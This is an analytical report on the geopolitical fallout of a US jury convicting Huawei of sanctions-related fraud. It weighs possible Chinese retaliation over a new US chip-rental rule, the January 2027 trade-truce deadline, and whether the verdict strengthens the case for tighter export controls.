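Before the jury reached its verdict, China had already threatened to retaliate over the US Commerce Department's new rule on renting advanced chips abroad. The department announced the rule on 16 November, two days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides did not resolve the matter, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

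China could retaliate by restricting exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. American companies use these minerals in products such as chips, fibre-optic cables and batteries. China had suspended a ban on these exports until late November. Beijing's only known response to the verdict was criticism. It has much more reason to retaliate over a rule that affects many Chinese companies than over a court case with sentencing almost a year away.

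Before the verdict, several analysts expected the dispute to get worse. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and called Trump "Xi's best option" for doing so. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University predicted that the summit would not change America's decision to compete with China. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expected more pressure from January, when a new Congress takes office, because Democrats had signalled they would push for stricter controls on advanced chips.

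A deadline on 10 January 2027 is probably more important than the verdict for Huawei's access to technology. The trade truce between Trump and Xi runs until that date, Ng reported. The suspension of the US rule on unlisted subsidiaries ends the same day. If the rule returns, it will cover those companies automatically, whereas Commerce would have to offer each of them a hearing before extending a denial order. Trump and Xi are next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

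The case could still become part of a trade deal. Trump could offer to support a settlement or grant a pardon, and Xi might value that because Huawei is one of China's most important companies. But there is no public evidence that either leader has proposed this. The conviction would also make such a deal harder for Trump to defend politically, because he would be helping a company that a jury found guilty of breaking sanctions on Iran.

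### Does the verdict strengthen the case for tighter controls?

In an interview for *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial* (Ganglani, 2026), Dexter Tiff Roberts, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said the verdict was unlikely to slow Huawei. He noted that the company had "already weathered years of sanctions" and predicted that the ruling would "only strengthen Beijing's resolve" to support it.

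Huawei's revenue largely supports the first forecast. Ganglani reports that it was 880.9 billion yuan ($126 billion) in 2025, a strong recovery from 2021 but still slightly below the 2020 record of about 891 billion yuan. Huawei survived the restrictions but lost several years of growth to them. The verdict takes away no further supplies, so it is unlikely to have a similar effect. The second forecast is harder to test because Beijing already had strong reasons to support China's leading maker of AI chips.

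However, US officials have described Huawei's crimes as a threat to national security. Joseph Nocella, the US attorney in Brooklyn, accused the company of a "decades-long pattern of endangering U.S. national security", and the Justice Department's Tysen Duva made a similar point. Neither concluded that Commerce should tighten its chip rules, but others easily could, because export controls depend partly on what buyers say about who they are and how they will use a product. The jury found that Huawei had deceived banks about its business, and prosecutors said it did this by presenting a company it controlled as an independent partner.

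That argument is strongest for enforcement. Sophgo allegedly also acted as an intermediary for Huawei in 2024 by buying TSMC chips on its behalf, which Sophgo denies. If Huawei has a record of hiding behind other companies, Commerce has good reason to make chip manufacturers check who their customers are. But Commerce had already introduced such a rule for foundries in 2025, before the verdict.

The convictions are much weaker evidence for restricting more kinds of technology, because the trial was not about AI chips or how to make them. Whether a ban on packaging machines would slow Huawei depends on how well Chinese companies can replace those machines, which the jury did not have to consider.

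Roberts is therefore probably right about Huawei's chip production, at least in the short term. The verdict is a better argument against relaxing the controls than for adding new ones, because an official who wants to approve sales to Huawei must now explain why Washington should trust a company convicted of deceiving banks and breaking sanctions. The verdict might not stop Trump from relaxing the controls, since his administration let ZTE buy American parts again the year after its guilty plea.
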